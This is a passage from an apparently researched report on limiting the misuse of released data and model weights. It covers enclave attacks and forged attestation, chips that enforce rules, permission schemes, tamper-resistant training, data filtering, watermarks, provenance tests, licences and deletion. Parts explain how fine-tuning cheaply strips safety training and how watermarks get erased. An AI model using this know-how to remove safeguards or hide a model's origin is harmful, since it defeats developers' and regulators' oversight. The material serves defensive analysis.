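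These attacks are possible because chipmakers gave up some protections to extend enclaves to large servers. Older enclaves on personal computers could encrypt 512 MB of memory, and the server versions can encrypt 1 TB. The server versions turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, so an observer can recognise repeats. They also can't check whether the data they read back is the latest version, and DDRop exploits this. Our developer's model takes up 1 TB, about 2,000 times what the older design could protect, so the developer can't go back to that design.

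The worst result for a locked release is forged attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to prove an enclave is genuine. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as an enclave, and a developer who checks its signature will find nothing wrong. They also passed off attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own. DDRop can also forge attestation on Intel TDX, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's product.

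Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that it doesn't offer protection against this kind of physical attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware. The Fabricked attack, by contrast, needed no physical access, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* lists firmware updates from AMD for several generations of processors. A developer can require customers to install such an update before it releases a key, but this doesn't help against attacks that only new hardware can fix.

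### Who owns the building

The makers' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's design distrusts a cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it to keep people from tampering with the machine. If our hospital runs the enclave in its own basement, the developer has to trust the hospital not to attack the machine, even though the lock is there so that the developer doesn't have to rely on the hospital's good behaviour. The hospital controls the software and can open the case whenever it likes without anyone outside knowing.

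If the enclave is in a third party's data centre, a customer who wants to extract the weights needs help from someone with access to the racks. One customer who succeeds can post the weights for everyone, so the developer has good reason to care about the chance that any of them does. Suppose there are 20 customers, and each has a 2% chance per year of attacking its own enclave successfully. The chance that at least one succeeds is 33%. If each also needed a corrupt technician and had a 5% chance of finding one, that chance would fall to 2%. These numbers are invented, and a customer with enough money could have a better chance of finding one.

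A guarded building isn't a complete defence either. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a data centre to give them access. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of enclave networks now verify that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors known to be in one. The developer could do the same before releasing its key, but the hospital would then have to send its encrypted scans to somebody else's building, which it had hoped to avoid.

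### Chips that enforce rules

Another proposal is for AI chips to check compliance with rules set by a government or manufacturer. Most of the political interest comes from American export controls, because smugglers can move a chip to a forbidden country after a legal sale.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Senate. As introduced, the bill would require the government to mandate location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law, and would require exporters to report chips that ended up in the wrong place. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away,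 since the signal travels both ways. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates location from such delays.

Other proposals limit how much a chip can compute. In 2024, researchers at RAND described *offline licensing*, in which a chip stops or slows down unless it has a signed licence for a certain amount of computation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second would use up a licence for $10^{21}$ operations in about 11.6 days. The owner would then need another, which the issuer could refuse. A 2025 design for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* uses a separate secure processor that monitors the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant casing and can enforce new rules as people agree on them.

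A chip can check rules about location or quantity fairly easily, but rules about purpose are much harder to check. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards designed to detect cryptocurrency mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one card, and by 2022 miners had software to get around it on most of the others. Mining at least is a repetitive calculation with a recognisable pattern, whereas a chip can't distinguish a tumour score for a radiologist from one for an insurer, because both require exactly the same arithmetic.

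Nvidia objected to remote controls in August 2025, arguing that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. China had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, so even a rumour of such controls can reduce sales. Hackers who obtained the signing key for licences could, depending on the design, stop many hospitals' machines at once or let everyone ignore the limits. An attacker could do much less harm with a feature that only reports a chip's location than with one that can turn the chip off.

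For a developer, the main weakness is that anyone with readable weights can run the model on one of the millions of accelerators already in use that lack these features. A rule-enforcing chip protects a particular model only if the developer also encrypts the weights for that chip, and then the physical attacks on enclaves apply again.

### Permission for every use

*OML* (Cheng, 2025) proposes requiring the owner's permission for each use of a model, even when it runs locally. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone may download and run the model, the owner can charge for each request, and nobody gets a useful answer without authorisation. The proposal is also backed by a company, Sentient, a start-up working on AI and cryptocurrency that published the idea in a 2024 white paper.

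Before using the model $M$ on an input $x$, the user obtains a permission $s(x)$ from the owner. The released version should then satisfy

$$M_{\text{OML}}(x, s(x)) \approx M(x)$$

and give useless output for any permission that isn't valid. A simple check of a digital signature at the start of the program would not achieve this, because the user could remove it. Cheng describes several better versions, which differ in whether they prevent unauthorised use or only detect it:

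| Version | How it works | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Hides the signature check throughout the program | Prevents use until somebody finds the check | No guarantee of how long that takes |
| Enclave | Releases the key to the weights inside protected hardware | Prevents use while the hardware is secure | Physical attacks |
| Encrypted computation | Produces an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt | Prevents use | About 1,000 times slower |
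| Mixture ("Melange") | Locks a small part of the model and obfuscates the rest | Prevents use, as far as its parts hold | Users may reconstruct the locked part |
| OML 1.0 | Puts secret fingerprints in the weights | Detects some unauthorised use | The copy works without permission |

The obfuscated version mixes the signature check into the model's arithmetic. Many neural networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with 0. Cheng suggests replacing everything below 1 with 1 when the signature is invalid. The values −2, 0.5 and 3 would then become 1, 1 and 3 instead of 0, 0.5 and 3. Repeated through many layers, these errors ruin the answer. Cheng concedes that such methods only make reverse engineering harder and are dangerous to rely on for valuable or high-risk models. This caution fits the limits on obfuscation that Barak and colleagues proved.

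Encrypted computation offers the strongest guarantee of the five. The user runs the model with encrypted weights and sends the encrypted answer to the owner to decrypt. But this is very slow, as with encrypted scans, and Casper and colleagues find existing systems practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. In the simplest version, the owner can also read the hospital's answer.

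The mixed approach is meant to save time by protecting only part of the model. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and that nobody yet understands well how the difficulty of reconstruction grows with the size of the model or the hidden part. If the hidden part runs on the owner's server, the server and the user's machine also have to exchange messages for every token.

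Cheng claims that even a perfect lock can't protect a model from a user who can buy unlimited answers, because the user can eventually build a copy from those answers. The owner therefore has to cap the number of permissions, much as a host limits requests to slow down distillation.

Nvidia has supported enclaves in its graphics processors' hardware since the Hopper chips, which include the H100, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026). Cheng's earlier version of the proposal rejected enclaves for large models because nobody sold a graphics processor with one, so that objection now appears outdated. Gu, Valdez and colleagues add that parts of the system are proprietary and undocumented, so outsiders have trouble verifying Nvidia's security claims.

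Requiring the owner's permission for each use doesn't automatically let the owner control its purpose. If the owner signs every request that comes with a payment, the insurer can get permission by paying. The owner has to verify identities to refuse insurers, and read questions to refuse dangerous ones. The hospital could keep its scans private only if the owner agreed to give permission without seeing them. The hospital would also depend on the owner's servers for every scan, as it would with a hosted model. Cheng hopes to prevent arbitrary refusals with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that apply published rules and that no single party can change.

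OML 1.0 drops advance permission. Users get working weights and promise to report their use, and the owner later queries suspicious services to see whether they respond like its model. This may be enough for a developer that is owed money by a large company with a public service. But it can't stop a first harmful use, and the owner can't query a model that someone runs privately. Cheng argues that permission has to come first when the harm is severe. He also admits that the stronger versions sacrifice too much speed and flexibility, and need too much hardware, to be practical for model creators now. As a partial solution, he suggests that customers use an ordinary hosted model and run the locked copy only to settle a dispute over whether the host gave them the right answer.

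### Training that resists tampering

A developer can instead build a limit into the weights, so that the limit works without an enclave or a network connection. *Tamper-resistant training* is meant to produce a model that still cannot or will not do something harmful after someone trains it further. In one common approach, the developer simulates this tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the tampering has less effect.

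Researchers measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best ordinary methods of safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often claim that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the claims are given in examples and the later results in steps. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples.

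The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed technical locks with fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject broke leading unlearning methods. Xiangyu Qi and his co-authors retested some tamper-resistant methods in 2024 and found that small changes to the test could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail. Developers therefore need to test against many kinds of tampering, including compression and merging with other models. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

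Methods whose effects last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode safety training, so users can undo it by accident, as they can with unlearning.

Another idea is to teach the model false information about a dangerous procedure, so that it gives confident but useless instructions. According to Casper and colleagues, these false beliefs don't yet persist reliably when someone approaches the subject differently. Even if they did, a student with an innocent question would get the same wrong answer.

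### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Data filtering* removes dangerous material before training, because a model can't be made to recall what it never learned. It has held up better than attempts to suppress knowledge after training.

In the best-known test, Kyle O'Brien and his co-authors in 2025 trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models did poorly on questions about that subject and about as well as unfiltered models on others. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods applied after training. Casper and colleagues assess the result favorably in their review, of which O'Brien is also a main author, but Bengio and colleagues also consider filtering more robust.

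A barrier of 10,000 steps sounds more expensive than it is. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens require

$$6 \times 6.9\times10^{9} \times 3\times10^{8} \approx 1.2\times10^{19}$$

operations. An accelerator that manages 400 trillion a second would finish in under nine hours, for about $26 at $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues also estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. For our developer's model, with a trillion parameters, the same calculation gives about $3,750, plus the trouble of obtaining enough suitable hardware. Neither sum would deter a serious attacker. Finding 300 million tokens of good material might, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

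Filtering a huge collection accurately is difficult too. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 100,000 of them dangerous, and a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly removes 1% of the rest. The filter would remove about 10 million harmless documents and leave 1,000 dangerous ones. O'Brien and his co-authors kept filtering below 1% of the computing used for training, but they also lost many harmless documents. A developer may discover mistakes only after training ends, and might then have to start again.

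Filtering also works better for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues find good evidence that it works for whole areas of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as offensive language or for narrow scientific topics. A filter that OpenAI's researchers tested on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out computer security knowledge raises a different problem, because much of what helps an attacker break into a system also helps a defender repair it.

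A user can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and his co-authors found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text containing the answers. Many models can now search the web, so a user may not need to retrain one. Researchers don't yet know how much worse a filtered model with web search does on complicated real tasks than one trained on the subject. People without training in biology generally search less well than biologists, and the same may be true of models.

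Both filtering and tamper-resistant training remove an ability for everyone. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist who download the filtered model get the same weights, which contain no information about who is using them or why. The developer could publish the filtered model and also host a complete one for approved biologists, checking who they are and how they use it. Leaving the hospital's scans out of training similarly prevents insurers from exploiting what the model would have learned from them, but it also prevents radiologists from benefiting.

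## Tracing, licensing and deletion once a copy is out

Once others have copies of data or model weights, the source can still try to find out who is using them, enforce an agreement, or get the copies deleted. A developer may suspect that a rival's new model is a renamed copy of its own, or a hospital may suspect that an insurer has trained a model on its scans. Either needs evidence before it can do much.

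### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer can put a *watermark*, or hidden mark, in its model so that it can recognise the model later. Casper and colleagues describe several kinds. Some change the program that chooses each token so that the output tends towards a statistical pattern, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can replace that program. Others are faint patterns in the weights, which the developer can check only if it obtains the file. A developer can also train the model to behave oddly in some way and check for that behaviour later just by asking the model questions.

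OML 1.0 uses this kind of behaviour, called a *fingerprint*. Suppose the developer trains its model to answer ten nonsense questions, each with an arbitrary word, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right word to each. There are 120 ways to pick three questions out of ten, so the chance that an unrelated model gets exactly three right is about 120 in a billion, or one in 8 million. If a suspicious service gets three right, the developer can be fairly sure where its model came from.

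Fingerprints rarely flag an unrelated model as a copy, but they can easily miss a real copy. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which watermarks became undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting less useful weights) or rounding the weights. Some marks resist deliberate removal but don't survive distillation. A customer who rounds the weights to fit a cheaper machine may erase the mark without knowing it was there.

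Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of a method for tracing the model. They caution that a developer may use one without reporting it. A developer with a secret mark has a reason not to disclose it.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer that added no mark can still look for copying by comparing the models' weights. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still resembles the original.

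*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and her co-authors, turns this into a statistical test. The units in a layer of a neural network can be listed in any order without changing the network's output. If two models are unrelated, unit 7 in one should resemble unit 7 in the other no more than it resembles unit 500. The test shuffles the units of one model many times and checks whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled ones do. For unrelated models, the chance that the original order beats all of 999 shuffles is 1 in 1,000.

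Zhu and her co-authors tested this on 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units before publishing the model, so the researchers built a second version that first works out which units correspond. It still worked on models disguised this way, and even when individual layers had been retrained, but it doesn't give an exact probability.

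Both versions need the weights of both models, and a rival that hosts its model won't hand them over. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić et al., 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' outputs. It checks whether two models continue the same prompts in the same way more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and it found 80–90% of the derived models.

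Another test uses the order of the training data. A model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled its data and kept a record of the order, it can check whether a suspect model also predicts the late texts better than the early ones. An unrelated model should show no such pattern. Rohith Kuditipudi and his co-authors tested more than 40 fine-tuned models this way in 2025. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million.

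These results are encouraging, but Casper and colleagues list several cases that current methods handle badly. People often make new models by averaging several old ones, but existing tests mostly look for a single parent. A distilled student has entirely new weights, so comparing them with the teacher's doesn't show that one came from the other. Someone trying to hide a model's origin can also combine several kinds of modification.

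### False alarms when copies are rare

Suppose a developer has a test that detects 90% of models derived from its own and wrongly flags 1% of other models. The developer runs it on 10,000 models from a sharing site, 20 of which are derived from its own. The test flags 18 of those 20 and about 100 of the other 9,980, so about 85% of the roughly 118 flagged models are false alarms.

The developer could run a second test with the same error rates on those 118 models. If the two tests make errors independently, about 16 derived models and one unrelated model would remain. But if both tests compare outputs, they may flag the same unrelated models because those models learned from the same public text as the developer's model.

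A test for derived models can do well in a published trial and still be wrong about most of the models it flags on a sharing site, where derived models are much rarer. If half the models in a trial are derived, and the test has 90% detection and 10% false alarms, 90% of the models it flags will be derived. On a sharing site with 20 derived models among 10,000, the same test would flag 18 derived models and 998 unrelated ones.

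With a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million, the developer could test all 10,000 models and expect almost no false alarms. It should therefore use a rough test only to choose which models to examine more closely, and an exact test before accusing anybody. Looking for descendants of its own model takes 10,000 comparisons, while mapping how all the models on the site are related would take about 50 million, because each must be compared with every other.

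A match also doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. If the developer published its weights under a permissive licence, most of the 20 derived models may be legal.

### Marked records and tests of training data

Mapmakers have long added fake streets to their maps so they can recognise copies. The hospital could similarly give each recipient a slightly different set of scans. Two versions of each of six scans make 64 combinations, enough to distinguish 50 recipients. If a set turns up on a shopping site, the hospital can tell whose copy it was, but not whether the recipient sold it or a hacker stole it. Two recipients who compare their files can find the differences and remove them.

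To detect training, the hospital can plant a random marker in its written reports:

1. It generates 1,000 random codes in the same format.
2. It puts one of them in the reports and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. Later, it measures how predictable a suspicious model finds each code.

If the model never saw the reports, the planted code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most predictable. The odds of three separate markers all coming first by chance are one in a billion. STAMP (2025) uses reworded versions of a whole document instead of codes. It detected four collections of test questions that had appeared only once in a model's training data and made up less than 0.001% of it.

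To trace whether a model was trained on its data, a hospital has to add markers, such as invented patients, before releasing the data. It also has to be able to measure how predictable a text is to the suspected model. The invented patients could mislead honest researchers unless they know which records to ignore.

Without a planted marker, a source can try *membership inference*, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular record. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than new text. But it also predicts ordinary text better than unusual text, so a routine report may look like training data when it isn't. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and his co-authors tested the strongest known version of the method on language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the method would correctly identify the training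 record less than 70% of the time under practical conditions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Combining 10,000 weak signals can produce strong evidence about a whole dataset, but it also magnifies any small bias. If the hospital compares its own scans with scans from another manufacturer's machine, the test may detect the difference between machines rather than whether the model was trained on the hospital's scans. Jie Zhang and co-authors argued in a 2025 paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, that a source generally can't measure the false-alarm rate, because it would need an otherwise identical model trained without its data. They consider random markers and a model's ability to reproduce long passages word for word to be sounder evidence.

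A developer accused of using the scans might want to prove that it didn't. Cryptographers have designed such proofs, but Casper and colleagues say that producing one for a large training run would take far too much computation. In practice, a source may learn more from rules that require developers to disclose what they trained on. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that many of the people the government consulted considered such rules a precondition for enforcing copyright. The government proposes to develop best practice on disclosure, but has not yet decided to legislate.

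### Data-use agreements and model licences

A *data-use agreement* is a contract between a source and a recipient, and it binds only those who sign it. The hospital's agreement could limit the developer to building a tumour detector, ban it from identifying patients or passing on the scans, set a deletion date, and let the hospital inspect its systems. It could also fix a payment for each breach, because the hospital may struggle to prove that a loss of patient privacy caused it financial loss.

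Under a *model licence*, a developer offers the weights to anyone who accepts its terms. Some licences ban particular uses, such as weapons or surveillance, and require people who pass on the model to include the same bans. Copyright could in principle let the developer enforce the terms against people who never accepted them, since copying a protected work requires the owner's permission. But the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, because a training program produces them rather than a person. If it doesn't, the developer may have no claim against someone who got the file from a third party without agreeing to the licence.

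Meta's terms for Llama banned military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's leading research academy, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to answer military questions and called it ChatBIT. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. But Meta had no practical way to stop the army from using the model, because it couldn't recall the weights and a Chinese court was very unlikely to order the army to delete them.

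ChatBIT was probably not very dangerous. The researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters couldn't confirm how well it worked. But the licence would have been equally ineffective against a dangerous model. A few days later, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Until then, the licence's ban on military use had in practice restrained the American government, which was the government most likely to obey it.

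Copyright holders can enforce licences against companies. The French firm Entr'ouvert published a program for managing logins under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone use the software but requires those who distribute works based on it to share the source code of those works. The telecoms company Orange built the program into a portal for the French government without meeting the licence's conditions. In February 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal ordered Orange to pay Entr'ouvert more than half a million euros. The case had taken over a decade, but Orange was easy to find, had plenty of money, and operated in the country where Entr'ouvert sued.

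According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026), a US appeals court has upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training its AI legal research service on material from Westlaw, a competing service owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service early the next year, more than five years before the appeal ended. Ross blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

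### Promises and orders to delete

Facebook learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and they assured Facebook that they had. In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people, although only about 270,000 had installed the app.

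Facebook relied on written assurances of deletion, and organizations that release data or model weights today can't get much better evidence. An inspector can find a copy on a company's servers, but no inspection can rule out a copy on a disk kept elsewhere. A secure enclave could prove that it erased its own copy, but not that nobody had made another one first. UK Biobank has even less assurance, because hundreds of institutions haven't confirmed that they deleted their copies.

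An American regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data:

- In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos.
- In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms developed with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. WW also paid $1.5 million.
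- In 2023 it required Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies, to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms derived from them.

These orders avoid the difficulties of machine unlearning, because the company destroys the whole model. They also remove the incentive to train on data without permission and apologise later. However, Everalbum seems to have lost little, since it said its newest model hadn't used those photos. Such orders would be hard to justify for a model trained mostly on lawful data. If our hospital's scans were 0.01% of a huge model's training data, a court might well award damages instead.

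A deletion order also has to cover what people have derived from the data, such as the assistant that learned from a support worker's correction in Ekelhart and colleagues' example. The FTC's orders therefore extend to models and algorithms based on the data. But an order against a company doesn't apply to strangers who downloaded its weights, and it may achieve little if the company has gone out of business. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt when the FTC issued a similar order against it in 2019.

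Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors, announced in September 2025, had narrower deletion terms. The company had downloaded millions of pirated books. A judge had ruled that American copyright law allowed training on books without permission, as fair use, but did not allow building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, but it did not have to destroy any model.

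### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

A source can also withdraw a public dataset and hope that people stop using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied the effects of withdrawal by analysing nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two had been withdrawn in 2019 after criticism: MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million photographs that Microsoft had gathered from the web, and DukeMTMC, which Duke University had made from camera footage of people walking on its campus.

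Researchers kept using both image datasets after they were withdrawn. Copies remained on file-sharing sites, and other people had already made new datasets by cleaning the images or adding labels. These derived datasets had their own names and download pages, so they stayed up when the originals were taken down. Models already trained on the images also remained. Someone using a derived dataset might not know that the original had been withdrawn, or why.

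Peng and his co-authors recommend that a dataset's creators keep managing it after publication and state clearly what people may do with it and with anything derived from it. This would help careful researchers, who would probably avoid a dataset if they knew it had been withdrawn, but others can still download the images.

### Whether weights are a copy of the training data

If a model's weights legally count as a copy of the works it was trained on, an author can object to anyone who distributes or imports the model. Otherwise, the author may have to sue whoever trained the model, in the country where they trained it. In November 2025, an English court and a German court ruled differently on this question within a week of each other.

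In the English case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of taking 12 million of its images to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability did not deny the copying but argued that none of it had happened in Britain. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that the company had trained the model on servers abroad. Getty dropped its claim about the training, so the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that the location of the training defeated the claim even though Stability was a British company with developers in Britain.

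Getty continued with a claim about imports. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model was such an article. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file of weights, but held that an infringing copy has to be or contain an actual copy. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

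In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce well-known lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models learn general patterns and don't store specific texts. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports the court's ruling that memorising lyrics in a model is itself an act of copying, and that showing them to a user is another. German law's exception for text and data mining covers the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but the court held that it doesn't cover training itself.

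The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a music generator. GEMA had entered the lyrics, title and style of six famous songs without describing the tune, and Suno had produced recognisable versions of the music. According to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*, the court held that a stored work counts as a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve it, even when the model doesn't display it openly. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that the court held Suno, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the results.

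The German test seems closer to how models work. Weights can't contain all of their training data. An early version of Stable Diffusion took up about 4 GB and was trained on roughly 2 billion images, or about two bytes per image. But in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors extracted near-identical copies of about 100 training images from it, after searching for 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated ones. The weights therefore held recoverable copies of a few images and only general patterns from most of the others. A rule based on whether a particular work can be retrieved can deal with both, though it gives nothing to the many authors whose work the model learned from but can't reproduce.

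These disputes may all continue. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, saying the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty was due to make its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The judgment against OpenAI wasn't final when The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* described it, and Suno has announced an appeal.

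The appeal in the English case could affect how developers release their models. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability brings weights into Britain only when people download them. Customers of the online version use weights on servers abroad. If Getty wins, British law might forbid distributing the downloadable model but allow people to use the same model online. Developers would then have a new reason to host their models rather than release them, and copyright owners would still have no control over their use.

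Copyright is of limited use to our hospital because a tumour detector returns a score, so nobody can prompt it to display a scan. Patients' privacy rights may help more. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If a developer used the data unlawfully, a regulator could in some cases order it to erase the model.

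### Which holders a source can reach

Suppose a source has a 50% chance of noticing a breach, a 50% chance of then identifying the holder, and a 50% chance of winning in a court that the holder can't ignore. It will succeed against one holder in eight. If a company expects to earn $1 million from a second product made with the hospital's scans, the penalty would have to exceed $8 million for the company to expect to lose money by breaking the agreement. Regular inspections would raise the chance of noticing a breach, so a smaller penalty could deter the company.

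These odds are best against an identifiable company that sells a public product, has assets to lose, and can be ordered by a court to disclose its records. Universities are also fairly easy to reach, because their researchers publish. Websites that host copies usually respond to legal notices, as GitHub did for UK Biobank.

A company in another country may be harder to hold liable. Getty failed partly because the training took place abroad. The Munich court did rule on Suno's training in the United States, but DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* explains that the court relied on a special rule for organisations that manage authors' rights. A hospital isn't such an organisation, so it couldn't use that rule.

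Developers mostly can't enforce their terms against thieves, armies and anonymous users. Tse and colleagues note that once a developer publishes weights, it can't see how people use them or trace a particular misuse to its source. If someone strips the safety training from our developer's model and uploads the result under a false name, an ancestry test can prove which model it came from, but the developer already knew that and still doesn't know whom to sue.

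## Choosing a measure and weighing its costs

A source should settle what it is protecting, and from whom, before it compares measures. It could work through six steps:

1. List the uses to permit and the uses to prevent.
2. Name the likely misuser: a careless partner, a competing firm, a criminal or a state.
3. Check whether an uncontrolled copy, or something equally good, already exists.
4. Ask whether recipients need the material itself or only answers computed from it.
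5. Choose the cheapest measure that stops the named misuser.
6. Decide in advance what would show that the measure has failed.

Zhang argues that AI developers routinely leave out their assumptions about who might misuse their models. He proposes describing a potential misuser by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A teenager with a free weekend differs on all six from a state agency with laboratories and ten years, and few measures that stop the teenager would stop the agency. Zhang wants developers to write the description down before they test a model, which makes it harder to choose a conveniently weak misuser after seeing the results. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis before a trial.

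### The hospital's choice

The hospital wants to allow its 10,000 scans to be used to train a tumour detector and for nothing else. The most likely misusers are a careless employee of the developer and the developer itself, which could profit from using the scans for a second product. Nobody outside the hospital has a copy yet, and the developer doesn't need one, because it only wants to take away the detector.

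A licence would probably deter the company, but it wouldn't prevent a careless leak. Suppose a leak would cost the hospital $10 million in compensation and lost trust, and a licensed copy has the 1% annual risk assumed earlier. The expected loss is then $100,000 a year. The hospital could instead have the developer train the detector on a machine that the hospital supervises. If this costs $60,000 a year and lowers the risk to 0.2%, it reduces the expected loss by $80,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

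Checking what leaves the machine takes little staff time. UK Biobank estimates more than 80 checkers for over 20,000 researchers, or about one for every 250. At that rate, ten engineers would take up roughly 4% of one checker's time. The finished detector is too big to check by hand, so the hospital also needs a reviewed training program and differential privacy.

If the developer can train only on its own accelerators, a secure enclave in a guarded data centre is the next cheapest option. It would lower throughput by 4% to 8%, so $10,000 of computing would cost about $420 to $870 more, although researchers measured that overhead on language models answering requests, not on detectors in training. Homomorphic encryption is 5,000 times slower, which would raise the $10,000 to $50 million. It would remove the need to trust a chipmaker, but that isn't one of the hospital's concerns.

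The hospital shouldn't assume the measure is working just because it hears of no leaks, since UK Biobank's own monitoring missed every listing of its data. Every few months, a member of staff could try to get a dummy scan past the checker. If the scan gets out, the hospital should close the machine until it knows why.

The choice reverses if the risk under a licence is 0.5% instead of 1%. The supervised machine would then cost $60,000 to avoid an expected loss of $30,000, and a licensed copy would be the better deal. The hospital can't measure the risk precisely enough to tell 0.5% from 1%. It has some reason to prefer the machine anyway, because patients would suffer much of the harm from a leak and have no say in the contract.

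### Marginal risk and the lag of open models

It is harder to tell whether a model has an equivalent, because other developers keep releasing new models. The *marginal risk* of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If criminals would cause $100 million of damage a year without the model and $103 million with it, the marginal risk is $3 million a year, however dangerous the model looks by itself.

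Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that small increases can add up. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the damage by less than 5%. It would allow 24 releases in a row that each raised the damage by 3%, which together would double it. Comparing every release with the models from one fixed year would reveal the trend, but nobody could withdraw the models already released.

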